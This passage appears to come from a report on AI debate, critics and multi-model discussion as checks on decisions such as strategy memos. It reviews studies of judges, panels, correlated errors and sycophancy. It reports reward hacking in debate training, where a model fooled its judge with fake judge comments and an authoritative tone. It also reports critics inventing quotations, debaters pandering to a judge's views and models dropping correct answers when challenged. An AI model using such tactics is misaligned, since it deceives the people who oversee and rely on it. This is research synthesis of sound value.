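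For the second condition, the researchers examined the judges' reasoning behind correct verdicts. Judges in the three successful pairings nearly always worked something out for themselves. The gpt-oss judge did so 67–82% of the time with only a proposer, but 16–31% of the time when a critic was added, because it tended to summarize the critic's opinion instead.

The second condition is less certain than the first. The same two of the five pairings failed both, so the results can't show whether checking matters separately. The later figures from Elasky and colleagues also cast doubt on how much the successful judges checked. The larger Qwen judge's recall, roughly the share of cases it classified correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Critics tend to be wrong on harder questions, which explains some of the drop, but the researchers suspect that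 judges mostly accepted the critic's verdict without checking it, despite instructions to do so. If so, the judge added little to the critic's verdict.

A commenter on their work objected that a critic who may agree with the proposer is just an aid to grading, and that macro-F1 could favour debate because it gives higher scores to judges who approve and reject in balanced proportions. The researchers accepted that their format isn't adversarial. On the second point, they showed that debate also raised ordinary accuracy, so the choice of metric affects the size of the gain more than whether there is one. Accuracy rose by about 11 percentage points on both logic pairings, 7.6 on code for the larger Qwen models, and 2.5 to 5 on mathematics for the two stronger pairings.

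Newer models have overtaken all of these, but the first condition concerns the gap between critic and judge, so it may still apply after the scores are out of date. A firm could test it by taking ten old memos whose faults it now knows, asking the critic and the executive separately which ones are sound, and comparing their answers with the known faults. It could also note whether the executive opens the sources the critic cites. Elasky and colleagues recommend a similar audit before anyone relies on a critic, and leave open whether their findings extend to tasks without a checkable answer.

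### People as judges

Carro and colleagues collected 507 judgements from people about scientific and technical developments such as nuclear fusion and supersonic aircraft. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In the consultancy condition, where a single adviser argued for either the true or the false statement, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

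The rise of 16 points probably overstates the benefit. The debate group started below 50%, and people who had been guessing would tend to score closer to 50% if they guessed again. The two groups' final scores differ by only 9 points, and with about 100 people in each condition, chance could easily produce a gap of that size. The result is encouraging but needs repeating, preferably with expert-checked statements, which this experiment lacked.

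After a debate, people who were more confident in their judgements were more likely to be right. Judgements with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100 were correct 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all judgements in that analysis. After consultancy, people became more confident but not more accurate.

Debate faces a harder test when judges already hold strong opinions, as executives often do. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues screened 650 people to find 34 who held mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 who were sceptical of them. The participants judged factual claims, for instance about cloth masks, before and after hearing from GPT-4o. The model had access to relevant sources, and participants could question it over three rounds. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448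 consultancies, in which the adviser argued for a randomly assigned answer.

Debate mainly helped people who already had the right answer to keep it. Participants with mainstream views moved from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancies. Sceptical participants' final accuracy was 69.0% after debate and 64.3% after consultancy, but the difference was not significant. People who began with the right answer gave it up about half the time when a consultant argued for a false one.

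People were overconfident in both conditions. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome, where lower is better. Someone who always answered 50% would score 0.25. Participants did slightly better than that after debates, scoring 0.231, and considerably worse after consultancies, scoring 0.335.

Debate's advantage here depends on how often the single consultant is wrong. Participants reached the right answer in 84% of the sessions where the consultant argued for the truth and in 37% of those where it argued for a falsehood. If people reacted the same way to a more reliable consultant, one that was right about 70% of the time would match debate's 70.1% accuracy, and one that was right more often would beat it. A debate always gives the wrong side an advocate, which is a drawback when the model's first answer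 is usually right. Nobody knows how often a model's first answer to a strategy question is right. The case for debate is stronger on the kinds of question where models are known to go wrong, such as those where the interviews contradict the spreadsheet.

### Models as judges

A firm might prefer to let a third model judge the debate to save the executive's time, but the evidence that this works is weaker. Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to several models and collected more than 75,000 judgements. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, which was not quite significant, and Google's small Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The other large models hardly changed.

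This is probably because the models already knew most of the facts. People started near 50% accuracy and could learn from the debaters, while most of the models started at 84% or higher, so a persuasive falsehood could lower their accuracy more. The researchers also used instructions to give some judges a false belief. Debate corrected a few of these (Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 3.5% to 20.2%), but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 13.1% to 8.1%.

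Rahman and colleagues had better results with model judges. Judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5% accuracy after debates, compared with 70.1% for the human participants and 69.8% for models without a persona. Carro and colleagues gave their judges similar instructions, but those judges did no better than people. Carro and colleagues suggest that the assigned beliefs overrode the models' knowledge to different degrees in the two studies.

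Prior knowledge helps less with strategy. A model's training may cover the oven industry in depth, but it won't include this firm's cash position or its supplier's habits unless someone supplies them. A model judge would therefore be closer to the people in these experiments, with more to learn from the debaters. It might also share the debaters' general leanings and so favor the fashionable recommendation whichever side argued for it.

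### Panels of judges

Combining several judges' votes can cancel out their random mistakes. When Carro and colleagues grouped their human judges and took a majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Weighting each vote by the judge's confidence gave 65.3%, the study's best result for human judges. The researchers calculated both results by regrouping judgements they had already collected, so no group voted together as a panel.

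Discussion did not clearly improve accuracy. Groups of two to four people were right 63.0% of the time after reading a debate and 62.2% after discussing it for up to ten minutes. When one person deliberated with two models that argued for opposite answers, accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which was not a significant change. An executive team that has read a debate might therefore decide just as accurately if members write down their votes before anyone speaks.

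Panels of models gained little from the debates, and panels of seven were no more accurate than panels of three. Requiring three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to reach a consensus made them less accurate. In panels where two of the three copies began with a true belief, accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9% during the discussion. Judges in the minority tended to give in, and those who were right did so more often than those who were wrong (25.8% against 17.7% in panels that did not require a consensus).

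Mixing models from different developers changed this. In mixed panels of three, the judges who were wrong gave in more often (25.8% against 18.7%), and discussion raised the accuracy of mixed panels of seven from 58.3% to 64.3%. Each judge in the mixed panels also had a different demographic persona, so the researchers can't say whether the models or the personas made the difference, though the theory of correlated errors suggests it was the models.

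*SLMJury* found the same weakness in discussions among small models judging whether an answer was correct. No group did better than its best member working alone. The best group fell short of its best member by 0.8 percentage points, and the best group that mixed different kinds of model fell short by 3.3.

### Debates without a right answer

Trade-offs, such as speed against cash, have no answer key. The closest experiment is *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), which used 145 moral dilemmas and disputed questions of opinion, including whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. Four models first answered each question repeatedly, in different wordings, and the researchers kept only the questions on which each model's answers were consistent.

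They then invented a judge who held the opposite view to each model, described that judge to the model, and let it choose which side to argue. The models tended to choose the side the judge was likely to favour over the one they had supported earlier. In one example, the model had put duty ahead of retribution, and the judge was a vindictive person inclined to take the law into their own hands. The models did the same when they were the only adviser.

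An executive who tells a model "I'm keen on this market" before asking for advice may get the same treatment. A debate with assigned sides avoids part of the problem, because one debater has to argue against the executive's view. Both debaters can still shape their arguments to suit that view if they know it, so it makes sense not to tell them what it is.

The judge in the debates was another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, instructed to be objective. It sided more often with debaters who were defending their own earlier view, which gives some support to the idea that sincere arguments are more convincing. But when GPT-5 compared pairs of arguments by the same model, it rated those that went against the model's own view as better, especially in clarity and relevance. A polished case may therefore be a poor sign of what the model would have recommended if nobody had assigned it a side.

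The judge also favoured the second debater when that debater could read the first one's argument. The later 2026 study avoided this by having both sides write at the same time and by running each debate in both orders. A user can also run both orders by making a second request with the memos swapped. These results don't show whether debate leads to better decisions on questions that require weighing considerations, because such questions have no right answer and the researchers could measure only who won.

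### Training a model against a critic

Only one of these experiments trained debaters, using the story questions. The rest used models as their developers had released them. The original proposal was to use debate in training, where a model plays many thousands of debates and changes in response to the results. Training through debate matters even to people who will never train a model, because it shows what debaters do when they have a strong incentive to win.

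In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged each solution eight times, and the share of favourable verdicts was the reward. This method, reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), is useful where there is no answer key. These problems had one, but the researchers used it only to measure the results.

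Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell, a pattern known as reward hacking. It declared problems flawed, adopted an authoritative tone and wrote fake comments from the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained these fake comments. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial.

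In the other condition, a critic attacked each solution before the judge voted. The same model played solver and critic, and the critic's reward was the share of votes the solver didn't get. The judge stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy no longer fell after its peak. The peak was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained directly on the true answers. The critic's 2.1-point gain is small, though it closes about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the true answers. Preventing the later decline is more valuable, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

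The method worked only because the researchers limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words. In early trials without a limit, the critiques grew longer, the critic won almost every time because length swayed the judge, and accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably teach the players to fool the judge unless something restrains them. However, a short critique may leave no room to explain a subtle error.

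Wells and colleagues saw the problem in a similar experiment in 2026. Their proposer's answers became more accurate, but the critic learned to condemn every solution emphatically, and the judge rejected more and more correct ones. In the longer version, the critic sometimes agreed with the solution at first, then denounced it in the last turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. Kenton and colleagues point out that the starting model had already nearly mastered the experiment's math problems, so it had little left to learn about mathematics or criticism. Their own critics behaved similarly before they imposed the word limit, so that limit may explain much of the difference between the two studies.

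Even with the limit, the critic was not a trustworthy adviser. One version of its instructions told it to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. It often conceded early in training but rarely by the end, because the reward for winning outweighed the instruction. It caught steps that the solver had skipped, but also quibbled over wording, such as whether the problem meant real or complex numbers.

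In a blog post about the study, Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues the case whatever the facts. They accept that it may lie because they keep only the solver's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. Over thousands of rounds of training, a critic that lies can still make the solver more careful. But an executive who reads the critique and believes a lie may strike a sound claim from the memo.

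### Whether the proposer should answer back

Someone who has a memo and a critique can also ask the proposer for a rebuttal. In the tests by Elasky and colleagues, adding rebuttals made almost no difference. On the successful pairings, judges reached the same verdict with and without them 94–99% of the time.

Rebuttals mattered more in training when the judge was weak. Kenton and colleagues saw no benefit from letting the solver answer the critic when they used their ordinary judge. They then turned off the judge's private reasoning and limited its response to fewer than 50 words, so that it could hardly solve a problem itself. The critic began to bluff by inventing quotations and accusing the solver of misreading the question, and the judge usually believed it. When the solver could reply, its replies were full of capital letters and accusations, but they drew the judge's attention back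 to the mathematics and nearly restored the ordinary judge's accuracy.

The research group Arcadia Alignment simulated training with less compute in *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026). For each of 28 questions, it had a model write 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique, then selected the best of each according to the judge's ratings. Selecting solutions by the judge's ratings alone made the chosen programs less accurate. Adding an ordinary critique reversed this, but selecting the most damaging critiques did not clearly improve accuracy further. Adding a reply raised accuracy on programming problems and logic puzzles but lowered it on formal mathematical proofs.

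Replies plausibly help mainly when the judge can't check an objection alone, but the evidence is mixed. The weakest judge in the mathematics tests scored 0.575 with rebuttals and 0.625 without them. A memo's reader can reasonably ask for replies only to the few objections they can't settle by looking something up, such as whether a local distributor would agree to carry the ovens. A stronger critique may be worth less than it seems, since one plain critique produced most of the improvement in these studies.

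### How debaters exploit a judge

Judge hacking means winning by exploiting the judge's weaknesses rather than by being right. Debaters in these experiments did this with length, emphasis, false quotations, claims of authority and a last word the opponent could not answer. They could also argue for whatever the judge already believed. They need not intend to deceive, because training rewards whatever wins, and a habit that sways the judge on every question is easier to learn than the mathematics of each one. Kenton and colleagues found signs of this when they trained on a fifth of the problems. Learning to convince the judge carried over to new problems better than learning to solve them did.

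A critic can also lose a debate when it is right. Arcadia Alignment ran its models without private reasoning, so the critic often named several supposed flaws and withdrew them before reaching a real one. By then the judge had reason to distrust it. A critic reviewing a memo should therefore check its objections before writing and send only those that survive the check.

Some obvious remedies failed. Kenton and colleagues showed the judge two solutions and asked which was better, hoping that a correct one would expose the other. The model learned to fool the judge even faster, because the judge often chose for reasons other than correctness. An executive who asks for two memos and picks the more convincing one is using a similar method. Splitting solutions into short numbered steps also did not help.

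Other precautions are easy to implement. A word limit removes the advantage of length, software can confirm that each quotation appears in its source, and simultaneous statements prevent either side from having the last word. These measures work best against tricks of presentation, but they don't prevent a debater from choosing true facts that favour one side.

A more radical response is to stop rewarding models for winning the debate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) has the models work together to reduce their disagreement to simple points that a weak judge can verify, and it reports that this helps weaker judges. Because the models have to agree only on where they disagree, they should be less likely to settle on a vague compromise. In the oven maker's case, they might reduce their disagreement to whether the subsidiary could survive a 15% price cut.

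## Experiments with models that read and answer each other

Many systems have no judge. Several models, often three copies of the same model, answer a question, read one another's answers, revise their own for two or three rounds and then vote. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) prints the typical instruction, under which each model must examine all the solutions, treat the others' reasoning as "additional advice" and give an updated answer.

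In 2023, Yilun Du and colleagues reported that this procedure improved answers to factual and arithmetic questions. As Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) explain in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, the improvement was relative to a single answer from the same model. That comparison doesn't show whether the discussion helped, because three copies that never read one another's answers can also beat a single copy by voting.

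### Discussion against a plain vote

Choi and colleagues proved that discussion among similar agents leaves their average accuracy unchanged. They also compared discussion with a plain vote by having five copies of a small model answer questions from seven tests, on subjects including arithmetic, medicine and common sense.

| Average accuracy on seven tests | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
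| One copy alone | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote of five, no discussion | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Vote after two rounds of discussion | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Vote after five rounds of discussion | 70.5% | 67.6% |

Accuracy fell most on arithmetic, where the Qwen copies' vote was right 99% of the time without discussion and 67% after three rounds. With a larger Qwen model, voting and discussion did about equally well on the two tests Choi and colleagues tried. Discussion did slightly better than voting on medical questions when the copies played different roles, such as doctor and psychologist (84.2% after two rounds, against 82.4% for a vote).

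Strategy memos can't be combined by majority vote. Of the tasks Choi and colleagues tried, the closest to writing one was summarizing news articles. After three rounds of discussion, the best summary in the group was about as close to the reference text as the best one written alone.

Wynn and colleagues formed ten groups of three from models of unequal ability (GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and the weaker Mistral 7B, all now old) and gave each group three tests. Two rounds of discussion lowered the accuracy of the majority vote in 21 of the 30 cases, although many of the changes were small enough to be due to chance. The largest drop, from 40% to 28%, was on general knowledge in a group of one Llama and two Mistrals. On the same test, a group with one of each model improved from 57.8% to 63.4%, but GPT-4o-mini alone scored 82.6%.

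Models in these groups changed from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. They were most likely to abandon a right answer when nobody else in the group shared it. Wynn and colleagues then promised the models a reward for each correct answer, but this did not significantly reduce how often they gave up right answers. Adding "care only about the truth" to a prompt will probably not help much either.

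### More agreement, including on wrong answers

Batra and colleagues had three copies of a small model discuss questions for three rounds, and compared this with a control in which each copy reconsidered alone. The 2,400 questions covered knowledge and reasoning, moral judgement, and safety, such as whether to refuse a harmful request.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 4 E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
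| Accuracy after discussion, compared with a vote on the first answers | +1.2 points | +0.5 points | +1.2 points |
| Unanimous wrong answers after discussion, compared with reconsidering alone | +3.1 points | +7.4 points | +3.6 points |

The accuracy gain for Llama could be chance. The increase in unanimous wrong answers is clearer, and for Llama they rose from 11.8% of questions to 19.2%. When the copies split two to one, a reader has some warning that the question is difficult, and discussion often removes that warning. When the Qwen copies' first majority answer was wrong, all three agreed on it 76% of the time after discussion, compared with 54% after reconsidering alone.

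Discussion mostly spreads the majority view. Among groups that began with a 2–1 split and ended unanimous, 73% to 83% adopted the original majority's view, depending on the model.

Some of the questions had no right answer, including policy questions such as whether legislators should face strict term limits. Policy questions resemble strategy analysis more closely than arithmetic problems do. On these, the Qwen copies became unanimous 34 percentage points more often after discussion than after reconsidering alone. The copies had no new facts about term limits, so their agreement is weak evidence of which policy is better.

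Longer discussions nearly eliminated the copies' independence. Batra and colleagues ran 600 of the questions for twelve rounds. Of the groups that disagreed at first, 94% to 99% were unanimous by the end, compared with about 36% when the copies reconsidered alone. By the formula for correlated errors, three copies counted as 1.02 to 1.07 independent opinions after twelve rounds of discussion, and as 1.70 to 2.10 if they had worked alone. All three models were small, and larger ones may be less influenced by each other's answers.

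### Answers chosen before the reasoning

Batra and colleagues also investigated when a copy changes its mind. In cases where a copy had changed its answer, they reran it and made it answer immediately after reading the other responses, before it wrote any reasoning. For Qwen, this immediate answer matched the changed answer 65.4% of the time, compared with 22.3% when copies reconsidered alone. The corresponding figures were 52.4% and 35.4% for Llama, and 48.5% and 12.6% for Gemma.

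Much of what a model writes after reading an objection may therefore justify a choice it has already made. If the proposer of the oven maker's memo replies with three paragraphs on why the critic is right, those paragraphs are weak evidence that it weighed the criticism. The chief executive still has to check whether the critic is right.

With Qwen, reading another copy's reasoning alone moved a copy towards the other's answer about twice as strongly as reading the bare answer did. This doesn't fit the simplest theory of discussion, which assumes that copies only count votes. But a copy can respond to reasons without being good at judging whether they are sound.

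The same text was also much more persuasive when Batra and colleagues labeled it as the copy's own earlier answer. Saying that the writer had a strong track record was persuasive too, more so than calling the writer a professor. A user who passes a critique to the proposer can avoid these influences by leaving out who wrote it and asking the proposer to check each disputed fact.

### Information split among agents

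Discussion should be most useful when each participant knows something the others don't. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test of this, modelled on the hidden-profile experiments with people. Groups of four agents discussed a choice between two options in hiring, investment or property, then voted. The facts that all four shared favoured the wrong option, while individual agents held the facts that should have decided the vote.

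Groups running Anthropic's Mythos 5 chose the right option about 85% of the time over 400 trials. Groups running the other Claude models did so 17% to 36% of the time, worse than a coin toss, because the facts all the agents had favored a wrong option. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the difficulty was in exchanging them. People in groups often fail to mention facts that only they know, or drop them once a consensus has formed, and Anthropic sees the same pattern in these groups of models.

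A firm could create this problem by giving one agent the accounts, another the customer interviews and a third the trade register, then asking them to agree on a market. If all the files fit in one model's context window, it is safer to give them all to that model and then give a critic the same files. Telling agents to trust a lone dissenter more is a risky remedy. In another of Anthropic's experiments, one of four sources sometimes lied, and the more it lied, the worse the listeners' decisions were.

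Cooperation worked better when the agents could divide up a search and didn't have to agree on one answer. Anthropic had 45 agents look for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects, sharing a forum and reviewing one another's findings. They found 266 flaws, while agents working separately found 21 with about a quarter as many tokens. The comparison favors the group because it also searched parts of the code that the separate agents were told not to search. Within the same parts, both methods used a similar number of tokens per flaw. But they found only 12 of the same flaws, which suggests that critics who search a memo in different ways may find more than critics who all follow the same procedure.

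### Pooling what two models find

Chen and colleagues calculated that perfect pooling of two models would remove 18% to 77% of the better one's mistakes. They also measured how much of that benefit remained in a real exchange between models. The models had to decide whether GPT-4's answers contained errors, on tasks such as solving a mathematics problem or checking a claim against evidence.

They tested the three arrangements from their theory. In the first, the models competed before a judge. In the second, the models revised towards agreement. In the third, the models cooperated by adding evidence the other had missed, conceding valid points, checking quotations and stating their confidence. The first model in each pair also served as judge. The table gives F2 scores averaged over ten runs. F2 is a 100-point scale that combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are real,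 and gives more weight to detection.

| Pair | Better model alone | Competitive | Consensus-seeking | Cooperative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B | 81.0 | 62.1 | 82.1 | 83.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o-mini | 81.0 | 71.0 | 82.4 | 83.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini and Mistral Small | 81.0 | 42.9 | 76.9 | 79.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral Small | 77.3 | 60.8 | 77.2 | 79.8 |

Competition did badly because the debaters misstated the task's requirements and made confident false claims, and the judge then missed real errors. Critics did much better in the experiments on logic and code, where they were free to agree with the proposer. Consensus-seeking helped slightly when the models were about equally good, but a stronger model paired with a weaker one often gave up a correct judgement to reach agreement.

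The cooperative exchange beat the better model by 2 to 3 points in three of the four pairs, but scored lower than the better model when GPT-4o-mini worked with the much weaker Mistral Small. Chen and colleagues also found that the exchange did better than repeatedly sampling one model with the same amount of computing, so extra computing doesn't explain the gain. These are old models, and the gain is small compared with what perfect pooling would achieve.

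The cooperative procedure also starts a discussion only when the two models' first verdicts differ. If both models rate a faulty answer as sound, it passes without discussion. The value of a second model therefore depends on how often it detects errors that the first one missed.

### Critics from the same company and from another

People often advise asking a model from a different company to review an answer. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) tested this advice on programs written by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, counting how many failing programs each reviewer fixed and how many working ones it broke.

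| Writer | Reviewer | Fixed | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 3 | 13 |

Claude's review helped GPT-5.5, but GPT-5.5's review made Claude's work significantly worse than no review. GPT-5.5 got most of the same benefit from reviewing its own programs, with a net gain of 15 compared with 21 when Claude reviewed them. These results suggest that a reviewer's ability matters more than whether another company made it.

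An outside reviewer can also raise a new kind of false alarm. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, about 9% of the false alarms from a different model seemed to come from gaps in that model's knowledge. In most of these, the reviewer claimed that a real feature or tool did not exist. The percentage is rough because the classification relied on unvalidated keywords. A critic of the oven maker's memo could make the same mistake about a competitor or regulation that appeared after the critic's training ended.

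Pavlíček and colleagues tested an outside critic on 300 factual claims, giving every system the same evidence. In one system, two models proposed quotations for and against each claim, and an auditor judged each quotation without knowing which side had offered it. Software then derived a verdict or abstained. When the system reached a verdict, it was right 77% to 81% of the time. Using a larger auditor, or one from another model family, did not make the system's verdicts more reliable. It also did not make them more independent of the verdicts that a single model reached by reading the evidence alone.

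The elaborate procedure wasn't worth its cost either. It gave the right verdict on at most 164 claims because it abstained on almost half of them, while a single small model got 186 right. Using the small model's answer whenever the procedure abstained raised the total to 195, but a majority vote over five answers from the small model alone got 196 right at a similar cost.

### Errors that models share

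*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked randomly among the wrong options. Some of this agreement is unsurprising, since a tempting wrong option can mislead two models independently. But more accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

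A model that judges another model's work will mark a wrong answer as correct if it makes the same mistake itself. Kim and colleagues found that judges therefore overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company as the judge.

Newer models share errors too. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses to 400 prompts. The three were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so they counted as only about 1.4 independent opinions. Across the six leading models in the study, errors were about as correlated between models from different companies (0.42) as among three Gemini models (0.40).

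Leading models shared far fewer errors with small open models (0.07). Adding five of these to the six leading models raised the number of independent opinions from 1.9 to 3.8. But the small models also made more mistakes, and the majority vote of all eleven was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. On a second set of prompts about safety, where the leading models were less accurate, the mixed group did better, with 71.3% against 68.0%.

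Different models can share an error and each repeat it when asked again. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 hard science questions, and all four answered six of them wrong. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model chose the same wrong answer, each usually gave it again on repeated runs, so asking each model several times would not have exposed these errors. The sample is small, and the overlap in errors between GPT-4.1 and the strongest Claude model could be due to chance.

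The evidence closest to strategy comes from forecasting. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 questions about real events and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. This figure overstates how similar the models' judgments are, because Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is the same for every model. Two uninformed forecasters who always answered close to 50% would have highly correlated errors even if they had nothing else in common. But all three models overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, and averaging their forecasts would not remove that bias.

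### A second model with the same leaning

None of these experiments asked a model to critique a strategy memo whose recommendation it already tended to favour. Claims about what such a critic could catch are therefore inferences from results on the errors and strategic preferences that models share, such as a preference for differentiation over low costs.

A second model that shares the leaning toward differentiation should still catch many errors unrelated to it. It can multiply 3,000 ovens by €20,000 correctly and find that the trade register lists 9,000 bakeries. It can also notice that a memo recommends a premium product although most of the customers interviewed said they buy on price. It is less likely to object when the memo leaves out price, because a gap in the argument is easy to miss when the conclusion seems natural.

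A second model's agreement is weak evidence if it recommends the same strategy to almost every company. Suppose that differentiation suits 70% of companies and low costs suit the other 30%. The second model, which hasn't seen the memo, recommends differentiation to 98% of the companies it suits and to 90% of those it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, its endorsement raises the probability that differentiation suits a company from 70% to only 72%.

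Disagreement would be rarer but much more informative. In the same example, the model recommends low costs to 10% of the companies they suit and 2% of the others, so a recommendation of low costs raises the chance that they are right from 30% to 68%. These numbers are invented, but the same asymmetry arises whenever a model nearly always gives the same advice. The asymmetry disappears if the user tells the model to argue for low costs, as it does with any critic told to object.

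An assigned critic can still help by producing claims to check. The user could ask what would have to be true of this company for a low-cost strategy to be the better choice. The model might answer that customers switch suppliers over small price differences and that the firm's factory is cheaper to run than its rivals'. The user can then settle both points from sales records and accounts, without relying on the model's judgment. Asking a third model to choose between the two strategies would reintroduce the leaning the models share.

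A small model from another developer may be a useful extra source of objections, since it shares fewer errors with the leading models. Its objections should go to a person who can check them. Putting it in a discussion with a stronger model risks the losses that Wynn and colleagues found, and giving it a vote may add more mistakes than it removes.

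## Experiments in which a user disputes a model's answer

Most people who doubt a chatbot's answer object in the same chat and see whether the answer changes, rather than bringing in a second model. This takes one line of typing, but a user who couldn't judge the first answer may not be able to judge the second one either.

In the standard experiment, a model answers a question with a known answer, the experimenter sends a scripted objection, and the model answers again. The cave rate is the share of right answers the model abandons, and the correction rate is the share of wrong answers it corrects. Models respond quite differently depending on whether the objection only expresses doubt (such as "Are you sure?"), names a rival answer, or names one and argues for it.

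### The first experiments

In *Are You Sure?*, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) disputed the answers of ten models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in 67,640 tests. The models changed 46% of their answers on average, and their accuracy fell by 17 percentage points. Accuracy fell by 8 points when the challenge was "Are you sure?" and by 23 when it was "I don't think so, are you sure?"

All ten models changed wrong answers more often than right ones, but their accuracy still fell. GPT-4, for example, changed 30% of its wrong answers and only 10% of its right ones. Since about 88% of its first answers were right, it lost roughly 9 points by changing right answers and could gain at most 3.5 by changing wrong ones.

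Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, challenged five assistants with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" On 98% of the questions, Claude 1.3 admitted to a mistake it hadn't made. The researchers attributed this sycophancy partly to training on human ratings, because raters tended to prefer responses that matched a user's views. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small open models at each stage of training and found that most of their sycophancy developed before any training on preferences. At that point, the models scored at least 92% as high on sycophancy tests as they did afterwards.

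### Bare challenges to later models

In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) gave four newer models 200 math and reasoning problems. They challenged each answer with "Are you sure?" and, separately, with "You are wrong!" The rates below are calculated from their counts.

| Model | Right at first | "Are you sure?": caved, corrected | Change in accuracy | "You are wrong!": caved, corrected | Change in accuracy |
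|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 84.5% | 1%, 23% | +2.5 points | 8%, 35% | −1.5 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.5% | 54%, 9% | −33 points | 23%, 16% | −9.5 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.5% | 7%, 14% | +0.5 points | 71%, 16% | −41 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 36.5% | 8%, 9% | +3 points | 19%, 14% | +2 points |

GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were about equally accurate at first, but mild doubt lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy far more than Claude's, while flat contradiction lowered Claude's far more. A user couldn't have predicted this from the models' first answers. Some of the smaller changes may be due to chance, since the experiment had no control in which the models answered again without being challenged.

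The best models of autumn 2026 hold firm much more often, at least on problems they can solve. In *TrussTutor-Bench*, Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen models correct student solutions to 200 problems about forces in a truss, a framework of connected bars. The student insisted that the solution was wrong and claimed that friends, a professor and the textbook's answer key all had a different result. Gemini 4 Argon still confirmed 98.5% of the solutions, GPT-6 Astra 96.5% and Claude Fable 5.1 92.5%. GPT-5.6 Sol confirmed only 78%, although it had solved 95.5% of the problems itself. On problems they had solved themselves, the models rejected between 1.6% (Gemini 4 Argon) and 50% (the open model GLM-5.3-Flash) of the correct solutions.

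The models were defending a student's work rather than their own, and Apostolakis and colleagues did not measure how often the models would have rejected that work if the student had asked neutrally. In a truss problem, a model can also ignore what the professor supposedly said and recalculate the forces, but it cannot check a recommendation to enter a market that way.

### When a challenge raises accuracy

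Challenging a model's answers raises its accuracy only when the share it initially gets right, *a*, is below the break-even accuracy, *c*/(*c* + *k*). Here *c* is the correction rate, the share of wrong answers the model corrects when challenged, and *k* is the cave rate, the share of right answers it abandons. Across *N* questions, the challenge makes *akN* right answers wrong and corrects (1 − *a*)*cN* wrong ones, so accuracy changes by (1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*. This is positive when *c* is greater than *a*(*c* + *k*), which is the same as *a* being below *c*/(*c* + *k*).

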